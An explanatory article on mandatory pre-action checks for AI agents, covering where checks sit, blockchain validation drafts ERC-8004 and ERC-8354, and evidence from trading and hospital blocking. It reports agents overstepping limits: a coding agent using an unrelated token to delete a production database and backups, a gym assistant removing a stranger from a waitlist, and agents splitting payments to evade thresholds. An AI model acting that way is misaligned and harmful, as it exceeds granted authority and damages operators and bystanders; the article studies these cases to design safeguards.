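# Mandatory checks before high-impact AI agent actions: evidence, independence, conflict rules, blocking power and liability

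## What is a mandatory check, and which agent actions would need one?

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal over several steps and acts through other software, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. A mandatory check is a test that one of these actions must pass before it can run. Warnings and logs reviewed afterwards are not mandatory checks, because they don't block the action.

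People disagree about where ordinary automation ends and agents begin. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence over multiple steps towards a user's goal. IMDA sorts the controls on agents into access controls (limits on what an agent can see, use or change), guardrails (software that monitors and constrains its behaviour) and human approvals. A mandatory check can use any of these, as long as it is placed where the action cannot bypass it.

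Most agent actions don't need a mandatory check. A bad summary of an internal meeting, for example, is only a nuisance. Following a single action from start to finish helps show when a check becomes worthwhile.

### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose a company uses an agent for purchasing. The agent proposes to pay $480,000 to a familiar supplier whose bank details changed two days ago.

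Someone in a company's finance team asks an AI agent to pay the invoices that are due. The agent's model reads an invoice, looks up the supplier's record and writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a function ("make payment") and fills in the payee, account number, amount and invoice reference. At this point the model has only produced text, and no money has moved. Ordinary software around the model then attaches a credential (a secret code that proves the request comes from the company) and sends the tool call to the bank, which moves the money. If the account belongs to a thief who empties it within the hour, the company may never get the money back.

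The company here is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. It is also the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and gives it tools and permissions, though it could have hired another firm to do that. (IMDA calls an operator a "deployer", and security engineers often use "principal" for any identity that can log in, including the agent's own.) The developer is the company that built the model or the agent product. A validator examines the proposed payment and gives a verdict. It might be a finance officer, a program that compares numbers, a second AI model or an outside firm. The enforcement point is the component that releases the payment only if the required verdict is present. One piece of software can do both jobs, but a validator without an enforcement point can only advise.

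At least four things could be wrong with this payment:

- The new bank details could belong to a fraudster.
- The amount could be wrong, say $480,000 for an invoice of $48,000.
- The company could have paid the same invoice last week.
- The invoice could be genuine and correct, and the agent could still have no authority to pay it.

The tool call looks normal in each of these cases. To catch the fault, a validator has to compare the call with something outside it: the supplier's confirmation, the purchase order, the ledger of past payments, or the record of who may approve what.

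The check could sit in the agent's written instructions, in the operator's software or at the bank. Written instructions ("always confirm new bank details") are the weakest option, because nothing stops the action if the model fails to follow them. IMDA advises operators to prefer rules in the surrounding system to rules in the prompt, especially for riskier actions. The operator's software could hold back the tool call before attaching the credential, when it can still consult the purchase order and the ledger. The bank has more information about the receiving account but much less about whether anybody ordered the goods.

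When a check runs matters as much as where it runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against systems that evaluate permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on an outdated "allow". In one of its scenarios, which resembles the payment above, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. In the $480,000 case, a validator's approval of the supplier from three days ago applied to a different bank account.

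A complete mandatory check has five parts. A standard of evidence states what someone must show before the payment can go through, for instance that the supplier itself confirmed the new account. Independence means the validator does not depend on the agent's version of the facts and gains nothing by approving. A conflict rule determines what happens when one validator approves while another refuses or never answers. Blocking power means a refusal stops the payment, whatever the agent tries next. A liability rule establishes in advance who bears the loss if the check lets a bad payment through or holds up a good one.

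### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in "staging", the copy of a system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to tell Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the production data, which real customers depended on, and its backups.

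On Saturday morning, people came to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane confirmed on Monday that the data had been recovered.

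Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane on the mechanism: the request carried a valid token, and Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, accepted the request as it would have from any script. So a check did run, and the request passed it because the token was genuine. The two accounts differ on why the token was so powerful. Crane says that every Railway token gave full control, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's set-up pages did not make the choice obvious. On either account, the agent had a power that nobody had meant to give it.

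A useful check would have had to detect that the volume served production, that nobody had asked for a deletion, that the token was meant for something else, and that a deletion through Railway's API could not be undone. No single party had all of this information. Railway was well placed to know that the deletion would be final. The agent's session at PocketOS contained the evidence that nobody had asked for it. Crane may have been the only person who knew what the token was for. A validator given only the request would probably have allowed it, because it was a well-formed command from a paying customer.

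A similar case followed PocketOS. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What counts as high-impact

A high-impact action here is one whose harm would be large, hard to reverse, or borne by people who did not agree to it. Each criterion includes actions that the other two would miss.

Reversibility is the test that official and commercial guidance uses most often, and it is a good one, but whether an action can be reversed depends at least as much on the system as on the action. Before the PocketOS case, a Railway customer who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the API was immediate. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that API deletions now get the same 48 hours, which makes the same command much less dangerous.

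An undo window also helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, kept by the security firm Manifold, in which the median incident took 70 days to be discovered. People notice a missing database within minutes, but they may not notice a supplier's altered bank details until the real supplier asks for its money a month later, when a 48-hour window would be no use. Recovery also doesn't cancel the harm done in the meantime, as the rental firms found out.

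Money is the easiest thing to measure, and companies already have spending limits to build on, but a limit based on money misses anything without a price. The PocketOS request, for example, had no amount in it. Vogel similarly notes that if a personal assistant makes a mistaken purchase, the shop may refund it, but nobody can take back an intimate disclosure.

The number of people affected is closer to what matters, but it is much harder to tell from a tool call. Railway received one command about one customer's volume, but the rental firms depended on that customer, and everyone with a booking depended on those firms.

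Harm to third parties deserves separate treatment because a principal can accept a risk for itself but not for a stranger. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant altered a gym-booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. Very little money was at stake. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded with a notice telling individuals to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking a gym class sounds like such a task. The assistant took a harmful action while doing a harmless task, which is a reason to classify each action separately.

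An action has legal effect if it creates, changes or ends somebody's rights or duties, for example by signing a contract or filing a complaint. IMDA treats reversibility and legal effect as connected, because a database change may be hard to reverse if it has already committed the company to a sale.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Money | Who else gets hurt | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
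| $480,000 payment to a new account | Only if the money is still there | $480,000 | The real supplier, if it goes unpaid | Meant to settle a debt |
| PocketOS volume deletion | Not through the API at the time; Railway later recovered the data | None in the request | Rental firms and their customers | None directly |
| Removal from a gym waiting list | Not by the agent | Almost none | One stranger | Slight |
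| Email that reveals a private matter | No | None | Whoever the email is about | Depends on the content |

A money test catches only the payment, while the definition with its three alternatives catches all four cases. But that definition also catches many other actions. Every email to an outsider is irreversible, for example, and IMDA lists sending communications alongside making payments and permanently deleting data. If a person had to approve each email, they would soon approve them without reading, a danger IMDA warns about as alert fatigue and automation bias.

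Organisations usually decide which actions need a check by sorting them into tiers. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends three in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*: low-risk, reversible actions run freely, medium-risk actions run while the operator receives a notice, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. Only the third tier contains a mandatory check. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA describes, scored every type of internal IT ticket on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review it. About 60% of tickets went to the agent alone, 30% needed an engineer's sign-off, and the agent did not touch the remaining 10%. Those figures suggest that mandatory checks need not slow most work down. Dayos's sorting seems a little generous, though, because it treats "access requests" as fully reversible,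 when a person whose access is withdrawn may still know what they read.

### Why a list or a threshold is not enough

The simplest way to run such a scheme is a fixed list of actions that need approval. Lists are inexpensive, predictable and easy to audit, but they can miss destructive actions that they don't cover, as the PocketOS case shows. The agent's rules, as Crane reproduces them, prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so a program that enforced the rule exactly as written would have allowed the deletion.

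An operator can make the list longer, but a general-purpose tool such as a command line offers countless ways to reach the same result. Commands of the same type can also have different effects. In an example IMDA takes from Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, a developer has approved a type of command for fetching documentation, and a later command of that type also writes an unexpected file. CodeBuddy can then ask for fresh approval. An operator can instead define the list by effects, such as "any deletion of data that has no copy elsewhere". This is closer to what people care about, but the validator must then work out what effect an action would have, which can take most of the effort. IMDA suggests refusing anything new by default until an approval policy exists for it.

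A money threshold has its own weakness, because a large payment can be split into smaller ones. If payments above $50,000 need a check, ten payments of $48,000 move $480,000 without one. In general, an amount A stays under a limit T if it is split into more than A/T equal payments. An agent can do this without intending to steal. If it is told to get a supplier paid and its $480,000 payment is refused, it may find that smaller payments go through. The Australian guidance calls this kind of behavior specification gaming, where an agent satisfies the letter of its task in a way that nobody wanted.

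The obvious fix is to limit the total paid to one supplier or bank account within, say, thirty days. That catches the ten payments, but it misses a sum spread over several accounts or agents unless someone adds those up too. A longer window also stops more ordinary business. Terminal 3, another company in IMDA's guidance, instead limits the whole job. Before each monthly payroll run, a human sets a ceiling for the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority before it executes. This suits payroll, where the total changes little from month to month, better than purchasing, which is less regular.

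A monetary threshold would not catch the change to the supplier's bank details that made the $480,000 payment dangerous, because the change itself moved no money. A company that checks large payments but lets an agent edit supplier records freely would do better to check the edits. IMDA's list of approval triggers includes atypical behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. A long-standing supplier with a two-day-old bank account could reasonably fall into that category, whatever the size of the payment.

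### Who decides the class of an action

The Australian guidance states that designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should not delegate that decision to the agent. An agent that misjudges what an action will do will often also misjudge whether it needs a check. In the PocketOS case, when Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are not reliable evidence of what went on inside a model. But if this one is even roughly right, an agent that sorted its own actions would have classed the deletion as harmless, and the check would never have started.

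Operators also have a reason to want fewer checks, because every stop slows them down. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation grants broad access precisely to reduce friction. IMDA suggests that users may add their own limits to the operator's, such as requiring approval for purchases above a chosen amount. That works well as long as users can only tighten the rules. The service that carries out the action should probably also help decide which actions need a check, since Railway knows whether a deletion is final and PocketOS may not. Crane argues for this on the grounds that a system prompt is only advice and that enforcement has to be built into the API and the token system.

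This still leaves out the people who never agreed to anything. The member who wanted a class and the supplier of the assistant had little reason to protect a stranger on the waiting list. The gym did have a reason, but its booking system accepted the change.

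## How does a mandatory check differ from a published validation signal?

A validation signal is a published score or opinion about an agent or its work, which other people may use or ignore. A mandatory check can rest on the same opinion, but it blocks the action if the opinion is unfavorable. With only a signal, the action runs unless someone reads the score and stops it.

Two draft standards for Ethereum show how a mandatory check differs from a published validation signal. Both are public, and one builds on the other. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. It also runs smart contracts, programs that can hold money and release it under set rules.

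### ERC-8004 and its Validation Registry

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for identifying and rating AI agents. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it for cases where one company's agent is hiring another company's agent and has no prior information about it. It defines three registries, each a smart contract. The Identity Registry gives every agent a number and a link to a file describing it. The Reputation Registry collects feedback from customers, and the Validation Registry records what validators conclude when they examine an agent's work.

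The revised text on Ethereum's standards site sets out the validation procedure as follows:

1. The agent's owner or operator sends a request to the registry. ("Operator" here means anyone the owner has authorised to manage the agent's entry, which is narrower than the organisation that runs the agent.) The request names one validator by its blockchain address and links to the data the validator will need, including inputs and outputs. It normally also carries a hash of that data, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the data.
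2. The validator examines the work by whatever method it likes. It might run the job again, check a mathematical proof that a model produced the output, or rely on secure hardware that vouches for the software inside it.
3. The validator replies with a whole number from 0 to 100. It can use only the two ends, 0 for a fail and 100 for a pass, or anything between. It may add a link to evidence and a tag saying what kind of validation this was.
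4. The validator may reply again to the same request, for example with a provisional score and then a final one.
5. Anyone can look up the result, or the number and average of an agent's scores, filtered by validator or by tag.

The August 2025 version of the standard required validators to register as agents, and a reply failed if it came more than a set number of seconds after the request. The revised text drops both rules, so any address can be a validator and requests never expire. The standard lets only the owner or operator open a request, but Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Validation Registry* (2026), a guide from a blockchain services company, says anyone can. The description in Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, a copy of the contract code, matches the standard, but it comes with a warning that the validation part is still under discussion and will change.

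The registry has had very little real use. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it in late April as running only on test networks. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed deployment on three main networks up to 13 May, so they could measure how the neighbouring reputation scores perform, but not validation scores.

### What a score leaves open

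Suppose the company with the $480,000 invoice asks a validator to review the proposed payment, and the registry shows a score of 100. The entry records that a particular address gave that score to data with a particular fingerprint. Whether the payment is safe depends on several things the standard leaves to others.

A validation score can be published without supporting evidence. The only compulsory parts of a reply are the fingerprint and the number, so a 100 with no evidence is as valid as a 100 with a long report. The number also has no fixed meaning. In Quicknode's example, an agent that passed 87 of 100 simulated attacks scores 87. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer who runs a validator for proposed trades gives an example in which the verdict is "caution" and the score of 78 reflects the validator's 0.78 confidence in that verdict. A reader who accepts anything above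 75 would let through an action that the validator had warned about. ERC-8126, another draft on Ethereum's site, describes a "risk score" from 0 to 100 that providers may also post to the registry, and a high risk score would ordinarily be bad news. The optional tag could show what a score means if people agreed on a vocabulary, but they have not yet done so.

A validation score can be accurate without covering the fact that matters for a particular action. A participant in the same thread listed five claims that look alike in the registry: that the agent's identity is real, that its inputs are what they appear to be, that it had authority to act, that a proof is valid, and that a particular piece of software took the action. All five could be true of the $480,000 payment even if the new bank account belonged to a thief.

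The standard also doesn't limit who can be a validator. The Reputation Registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, although Xiong and colleagues point out that an owner can evade this rule by funding a new wallet. The validation part has no such rule, so an owner could name a friend or a second address it controls. *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension for groups of validators, calls the validation registry "deliberately unopinionated about who validates" and supports that choice. It also warns that validation by a single party is worthless if that party colludes with the agent. Quicknode suggests that readers check a validator's history, since one that gives everyone 95 or more will start to look suspicious. This can help identify an established validator that has become unreliable, but a new address has no history to check.

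An owner who dislikes a score can request another one elsewhere. Both results stay on the public record, but the standard has no rule for deciding between them. It only provides an average, which can hide a single refusal.

The agent can make the payment without waiting for a validator's score. According to Quicknode, if the named validator never replies, the request stays open, and the requester's only remedy is to ask another validator. The agent can also ignore a score, because the payment doesn't pass through the registry.

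The standard also leaves validators' incentives and "slashing" (confiscating a deposit that a validator has put up as security) outside its scope. If the company loses $480,000 after relying on a score of 100, nothing in ERC-8004 makes the validator pay any of it. The developer of the trade validator sees a particular gap for validators that give judgements, because someone can prove a calculation wrong by rerunning it but can't test a single judgement that way. The developer's remedy is a public track record, with every verdict published before the outcome is known. This puts the validator's reputation at risk but doesn't compensate the company.

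### What the registry permits and what it compels

Most of the wording in ERC-8004 concerns finished work, since a request includes the agent's outputs. But an owner can also submit an action that the agent has only proposed. The trade validator's developer already does this with their own trading bot, which gets a verdict before entering any trade. The developer also suggests using the registry's repeat replies to give a verdict before the action and an update once the result is in.

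A request can come before the action, but the contract only controls what enters the record. It accepts a request only from someone who controls the agent's entry, a reply only from the named validator, and a score only up to 100. These rules protect the record from forged entries. The trading bot stops after a bad verdict only if its developer built it to, and another bot could read the same verdict and trade anyway.

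*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) describes the older standard, ERC-8004, as recording identity, reputation and validation after an agent has acted. It accepts that these records help people choose whom to deal with, but calls the standard "useless for interdiction", meaning for stopping an action before it happens. The description is a little unfair, because the interface allows a request in advance. The conclusion still holds, because neither the company's payment software nor the bank has to check the registry, so even a score of 5 published an hour before the payment would not stop it. Similarly, a terrible public score for the agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have made no difference unless Railway's API had looked it up before accepting the command.

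### ERC-8354, where the action needs a verdict

ERC-8354, a draft from July 2026, requires a verdict before an action can proceed. Fatonie and colleagues compare it to a company expense card. Nobody approves each purchase in advance, but the card network applies its own fraud rules to every transaction. It keeps those rules secret because people could use published rules to work out how to evade them.

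In the draft, an organisation called a policy domain keeps a set of rules off the blockchain and publishes only their hash. When an agent proposes an action, the domain's software evaluates it, so the agent does not evaluate its own action and has no access to the rules. If the rules allow the action, the software issues a verdict with a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic proof shows that a program applied the rules matching the published hash and returned "allow", without revealing the rules. A smart contract called a guard verifies the proof before the action runs. If verification fails, the whole transaction fails.

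The verdict covers one exact action. It contains a fingerprint C, which the draft defines in this way (with shorter names here):

C = H(chain, domain, agent, target, value, H(data), n)

H is a hash function. The target is the address that will receive the call, the value is the amount of the blockchain's own currency sent with it, and the data contains the instructions. The counter n rises with each action the agent takes, so two otherwise identical payments have different fingerprints and each needs its own verdict. Just before acting, the protected contract recalculates the fingerprint C from the real action and compares it with the one in the verdict. If an agent obtains a verdict for a $48,000 payment to one account and then submits a $480,000 payment to another, the fingerprints won't match and no money will move.

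The guard also rejects a verdict that has expired, that somebody has already used, that comes from an account with no right to use it, or that is based on rules the domain replaced too long ago. The design fails closed, meaning that the action doesn't happen if the check ends in a refusal, returns no answer or cannot be completed. The draft labels different kinds of refusal, for instance to separate a broken rule from a failure to evaluate the action. In the supplier example, these tests would prevent a stale approval for a payment to the old bank account from releasing a payment to the new one.

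Fatonie and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict proves only that the domain's program applied a policy, not that the policy is good. A domain whose only rule is "allow everything" would produce valid proofs, and so would a program with a bug that made it consistently misread the rules. Suppose the company's policy is to pay any supplier on its approved list up to $500,000, and a fraudster has changed a supplier's account number on that list. The verdict would be "allow", the proof would be valid, and the guard, working as designed, would release the money to the fraudster.

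Secrecy also has a drawback, because a refused agent cannot tell whether the domain applied a harsh rule correctly or a fair rule wrongly. The domain can show its rules to an auditor, who can confirm that they match the published hash, but the draft does not require this. Fatonie and colleagues suggest treating a domain that won't show its rules to anyone as "an unaccountable oracle with extra steps".

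The guard also makes the agent depend on the domain's software being online. Any verdict that stays valid long enough for the agent to keep working through a short outage could also let it keep using a permission that the domain has since withdrawn.

ERC-8354 protects only transactions that pass through a contract built to use it, and contracts without a guard work as before. An ordinary bank transfer or a deletion at a cloud company would need an equivalent guard at the bank or in the cloud company's API. The software is also at an early stage. On 5 August, Fatonie and colleagues reported in the project's public discussion that the code was unaudited and could prove only that an action was on a list of permitted actions. A real proof had passed through the guard by then, but the program for richer rules was still a sketch.

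### The case for signals

There are good reasons to publish validation scores and leave people free to ignore them, the simplest being that people need different amounts of assurance. De Rossi and colleagues want security to be proportional to the value at risk, from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. Someone ordering a pizza can reasonably ignore validators, while a hospital might insist on a score of 95 or more from a laboratory it already trusts. A single compulsory threshold would be either needlessly strict for the pizza order or dangerously low for the hospital.

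Published signals also work without an appointed gatekeeper. Someone has to choose the validator for a mandatory check, and they can favour friends, exclude rivals or choose badly. With an open registry, anyone can start validating and try to build a record that others will trust. Quicknode notes that no central authority approves validators, and that a requester can pick a particular audit firm because the requester's customers trust it. If the firm becomes careless or expensive, the requester can switch to another.

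Mistakes in a published signal probably also do less harm than mistakes in a mandatory check. An unfairly low score is one opinion, which the agent's owner can answer with evidence or a second opinion, but an unfair refusal by a guard stops the work immediately. Under ERC-8354, the agent may not be able to find out why it was refused.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes the purpose of registries like ERC-8004 as helping one party decide whether to recognise, trust or challenge another. Stopping a single bad payment is a different task. A company choosing among fifty purchasing agents would learn more from a long public record than from a guard that checks only one transaction.

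But experience with ERC-8004 so far is not encouraging. Xiong and colleagues counted more than 170,000 agents registered on three networks within a few months, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the network, had a valid description file and at least one working service. OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* classed about 95% of the agents on Ethereum's main network as inactive. Reputation scores were also cheap to fake. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of one piece of feedback at about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. They flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as likely to belong to coordinated groups of fake identities. On Base, which had the highest proportion of flagged reviewers, removing their feedback left 87% of the rated agents with no valid feedback.

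Validation should resist this better, because only the named validator can reply, so strangers cannot flood an agent with scores, and readers can ignore validators they don't recognise. But this only works for readers who already know which validators deserve trust. Everyone else will need a service that sorts validators, so competition among validators may only shift gatekeeping to that service. CryptoSlate makes the same point about feedback data, where whoever runs the best indexes and filters could become a new gatekeeper.

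The party that relies on the score also gets to choose the threshold, but a wrong decision may harm someone else. For example, the stranger who lost a place on the gym's waiting list had no say in the threshold.

### Turning a signal into a check

A relying party, meaning anyone who makes a decision based on a score, can turn it into a check by making it a condition. Suppose the company's supplier accepts digital dollars, and the company puts the $480,000 in escrow, a smart contract that holds the money until certain conditions are met. The contract could look up the validation result and release the payment only if all of these are true:

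- the validator is on the company's own list;
- the score is at least T, the company's threshold;
- the score is no older than D days;
- the fingerprint in the request matches the payment that the contract is about to make.

The money now stays in escrow if the validator's score is low or missing. The registry works as before, but the escrow contract has become an enforcement point. The company has had to supply almost everything that ERC-8004 leaves open, including a deadline for returning the money if the validator never replies. It also has to decide whether to act on a provisional score, because the payment cannot be reversed if the validator later lowers its score.

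The fingerprint condition is easy to overlook. A participant in the *ERC-8004* thread pointed out that requests in an early version identified the work only by a fingerprint of its data, so nobody could refer to the work before it existed. An agent could therefore get an easier task validated and use the result to collect the escrow for a harder one. With a payment, the company can avoid this by fixing the payee, account and amount beforehand and letting the contract calculate the fingerprint, as in ERC-8354. The problem is harder to avoid when the escrow is for a report that nobody has written yet.

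An outside protocol can also supply the missing penalties. In the same thread, the developers of AgentChain describe a connection between the registry and their own dispute system. Anyone watching can challenge a result during a set period, and both sides put deposits at stake. The two sides then narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation. Each round cuts the disputed stretch to about an eighth, so a computation of 4 billion steps takes 11 rounds. A proof of that one step settles the dispute, and the winner takes both deposits and the escrow. This rule determines who pays only when a computer can settle the question by running the work again, so it would not help establish whether a bank account belongs to a supplier.

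The results of a mandatory check can also become published validation signals. ERC-8354 recommends that the guard post a record to ERC-8004's Validation Registry after each successful verdict, so that an agent builds up a public history of compliance. This history could be misleading, because an agent has no reason to submit a refused action to the blockchain. Unless somebody records refusals separately, an agent that the domain refused 99 times and allowed once would have one pass on its record and no failures.

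The table compares the two drafts on the five parts of a complete mandatory check.

| Part | ERC-8004's Validation Registry | ERC-8354's guard and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of evidence | A number from 0 to 100; supporting evidence is optional | Proof that the domain's rules allow this exact action; the domain decides what the rules require |
| Independence | The agent's owner or operator can name any address | The domain's software decides, not the agent; the domain may still belong to the agent's operator |
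| Conflict rule | None; readers can look up an average | None for several validators; one domain's rules decide |
| Blocking power | None, unless a relying party makes the score a condition | Yes, for actions that go through a guarded contract |
| Liability rule | Outside the standard's scope | None |

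## Does blocking prevent more harm than warning?

A hard block stops an action, and the person taking it cannot override the block. A soft block is a warning that the person can dismiss. Guards like the one in ERC-8354 are too new to have a track record, so the best evidence on blocking and warning comes from trading and medicine, where people have used both for years. All of this evidence is about actions taken by people, not AI agents.

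Hard blocks clearly stop more of the actions they target than warnings do. It is much less certain that they prevent more harm, because few researchers have measured harm directly and a block can hurt someone by stopping an action they needed.

### The Citigroup trade of 2 May 2022

On a British public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a set of orders in many companies at once. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks. The FCA and another British regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm and published detailed accounts of the error.

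The trader did check the total. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, but the price data was missing, so the software used a price of -1 and the field showed -58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't look at them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 lines visible at a time. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) counts 65 of them as hard blocks and the rest as soft. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose to override without scrolling down. The soft warning about the value of the whole basket, which was far above a soft limit of $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. A final confirmation box then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The length of the list can't fully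 explain why the trader went ahead, since this box was short and its total was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The hard blocks applied to each stock separately. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 orders. The rest went to CitiSmart, the firm's electronic trading system, where an algorithm began selling the shares in small portions.

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
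|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single stocks | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks | None | $196 billion |
| CitiSmart refuses seven orders | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions after selling begins | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Trader cancels after 14 minutes | Everything unsold | $1.4 billion already sold |

The regulators' figures differ slightly because they measured the orders at different points. The PRA gives $196 billion, the value of the orders that reached CitiSmart. In its press release, the FCA gives $189 billion, the value left after CitiSmart refused seven orders because of missing data and closed markets. The FCA also counts those seven orders in the $255 billion the release describes as blocked.

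An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million. Warnings to other staff had not helped either. CitiSmart issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The covering team did not pass them on, and it was the trader who found the mistake.

The firm's European desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that this block would have cancelled the entire basket. A hard limit on each order relative to the stock's average daily trading volume would have done the same, and the firm already applied one to orders that bypassed CitiSmart's algorithms. The firm added both limits for the European desk eleven days after the error.

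Hard blocks on size work best against errors far outside normal business. A $4 billion limit, almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, would rarely stop a genuine trade and would still have caught this error by a wide margin. But a mistaken basket of $3 billion would pass under it, and only the other limits and the same easily dismissed warnings could stop it.

### A randomised trial in two hospitals

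One disaster can't show how often warnings fail, because regulators publish notices about trades that went wrong, not about traders who read a warning and corrected the order. A randomised trial avoids this problem by counting every alert, whether or not it worked.

Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* that they and their colleagues ran at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The trial began in August 2006, and they published it in 2010. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

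The researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians (1,981 by another count) to two groups. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians about the risk. In the other group, the ordering software blocked the order. The block was "nearly hard", because a clinician could still get the drug by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. Clinicians used the pneumonia exception for only seven alerts.

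The researchers counted a success when the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of 194 alerts in the group with the block, and on 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the software would have issued an alert. The block worked best in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the two groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the blocking group did not get a drug when they needed it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as preventive treatment. The other two waited for warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it worried about the patients in the control group.

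Accounts differ on whether the four patients were harmed. Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said that none of the four came to harm. But Strom told the *Wall Street Journal* that introducing the block "actually hurt people", a remark quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The disagreement may be over what counts as harm. A patient who goes three days without a necessary anticoagulant is at risk even if no clot forms. On the published evidence, the four patients faced that kind of risk but seem not to have developed an infection or clot as a result.

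The 194 alerts involved 52 patients, so about one in thirteen had a treatment delayed or missed. The block produced 111 successes, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. This is a large change in prescribing, but the researchers did not count how many bleeds it prevented. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. The trial also compared the block with a phone call, so we can't tell from it how the same block would have compared with an on-screen warning.

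The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. According to Penn Medicine, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A block without exceptions would have been wrong for those patients.

### Hard blocks against soft blocks

In 2018, Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard blocks in medical software. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, only four of the studies compared hard blocks with soft ones. Hard blocks did better in three. The fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining patients, found no difference. None of the studies compared how many patients suffered harm under each type.

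Duplicate laboratory tests provide one of the clearer comparisons between blocking and warning. In *Reducing duplicate testing* (2015), a hard block required the doctor to phone the laboratory and justify the repeat test, while a soft alert let the doctor continue without giving a reason. Procop, a doctor who worked on the scheme, told *Today's Hospitalist* that the soft alerts were "nowhere near as effective". The soft alerts still cut duplicate orders by slightly more than half. Over two years the hard block stopped 11,790 duplicate orders with no reported ill effects, according to an abstract by Procop and colleagues that IVTeam reproduced.

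That block was safer than Strom's mainly because a mistaken refusal did less harm. If the software wrongly refused a repeat blood test, the doctor usually still had a recent result and could order a new test by phone. A patient who needs warfarin has no similar fallback when the software wrongly refuses the order.

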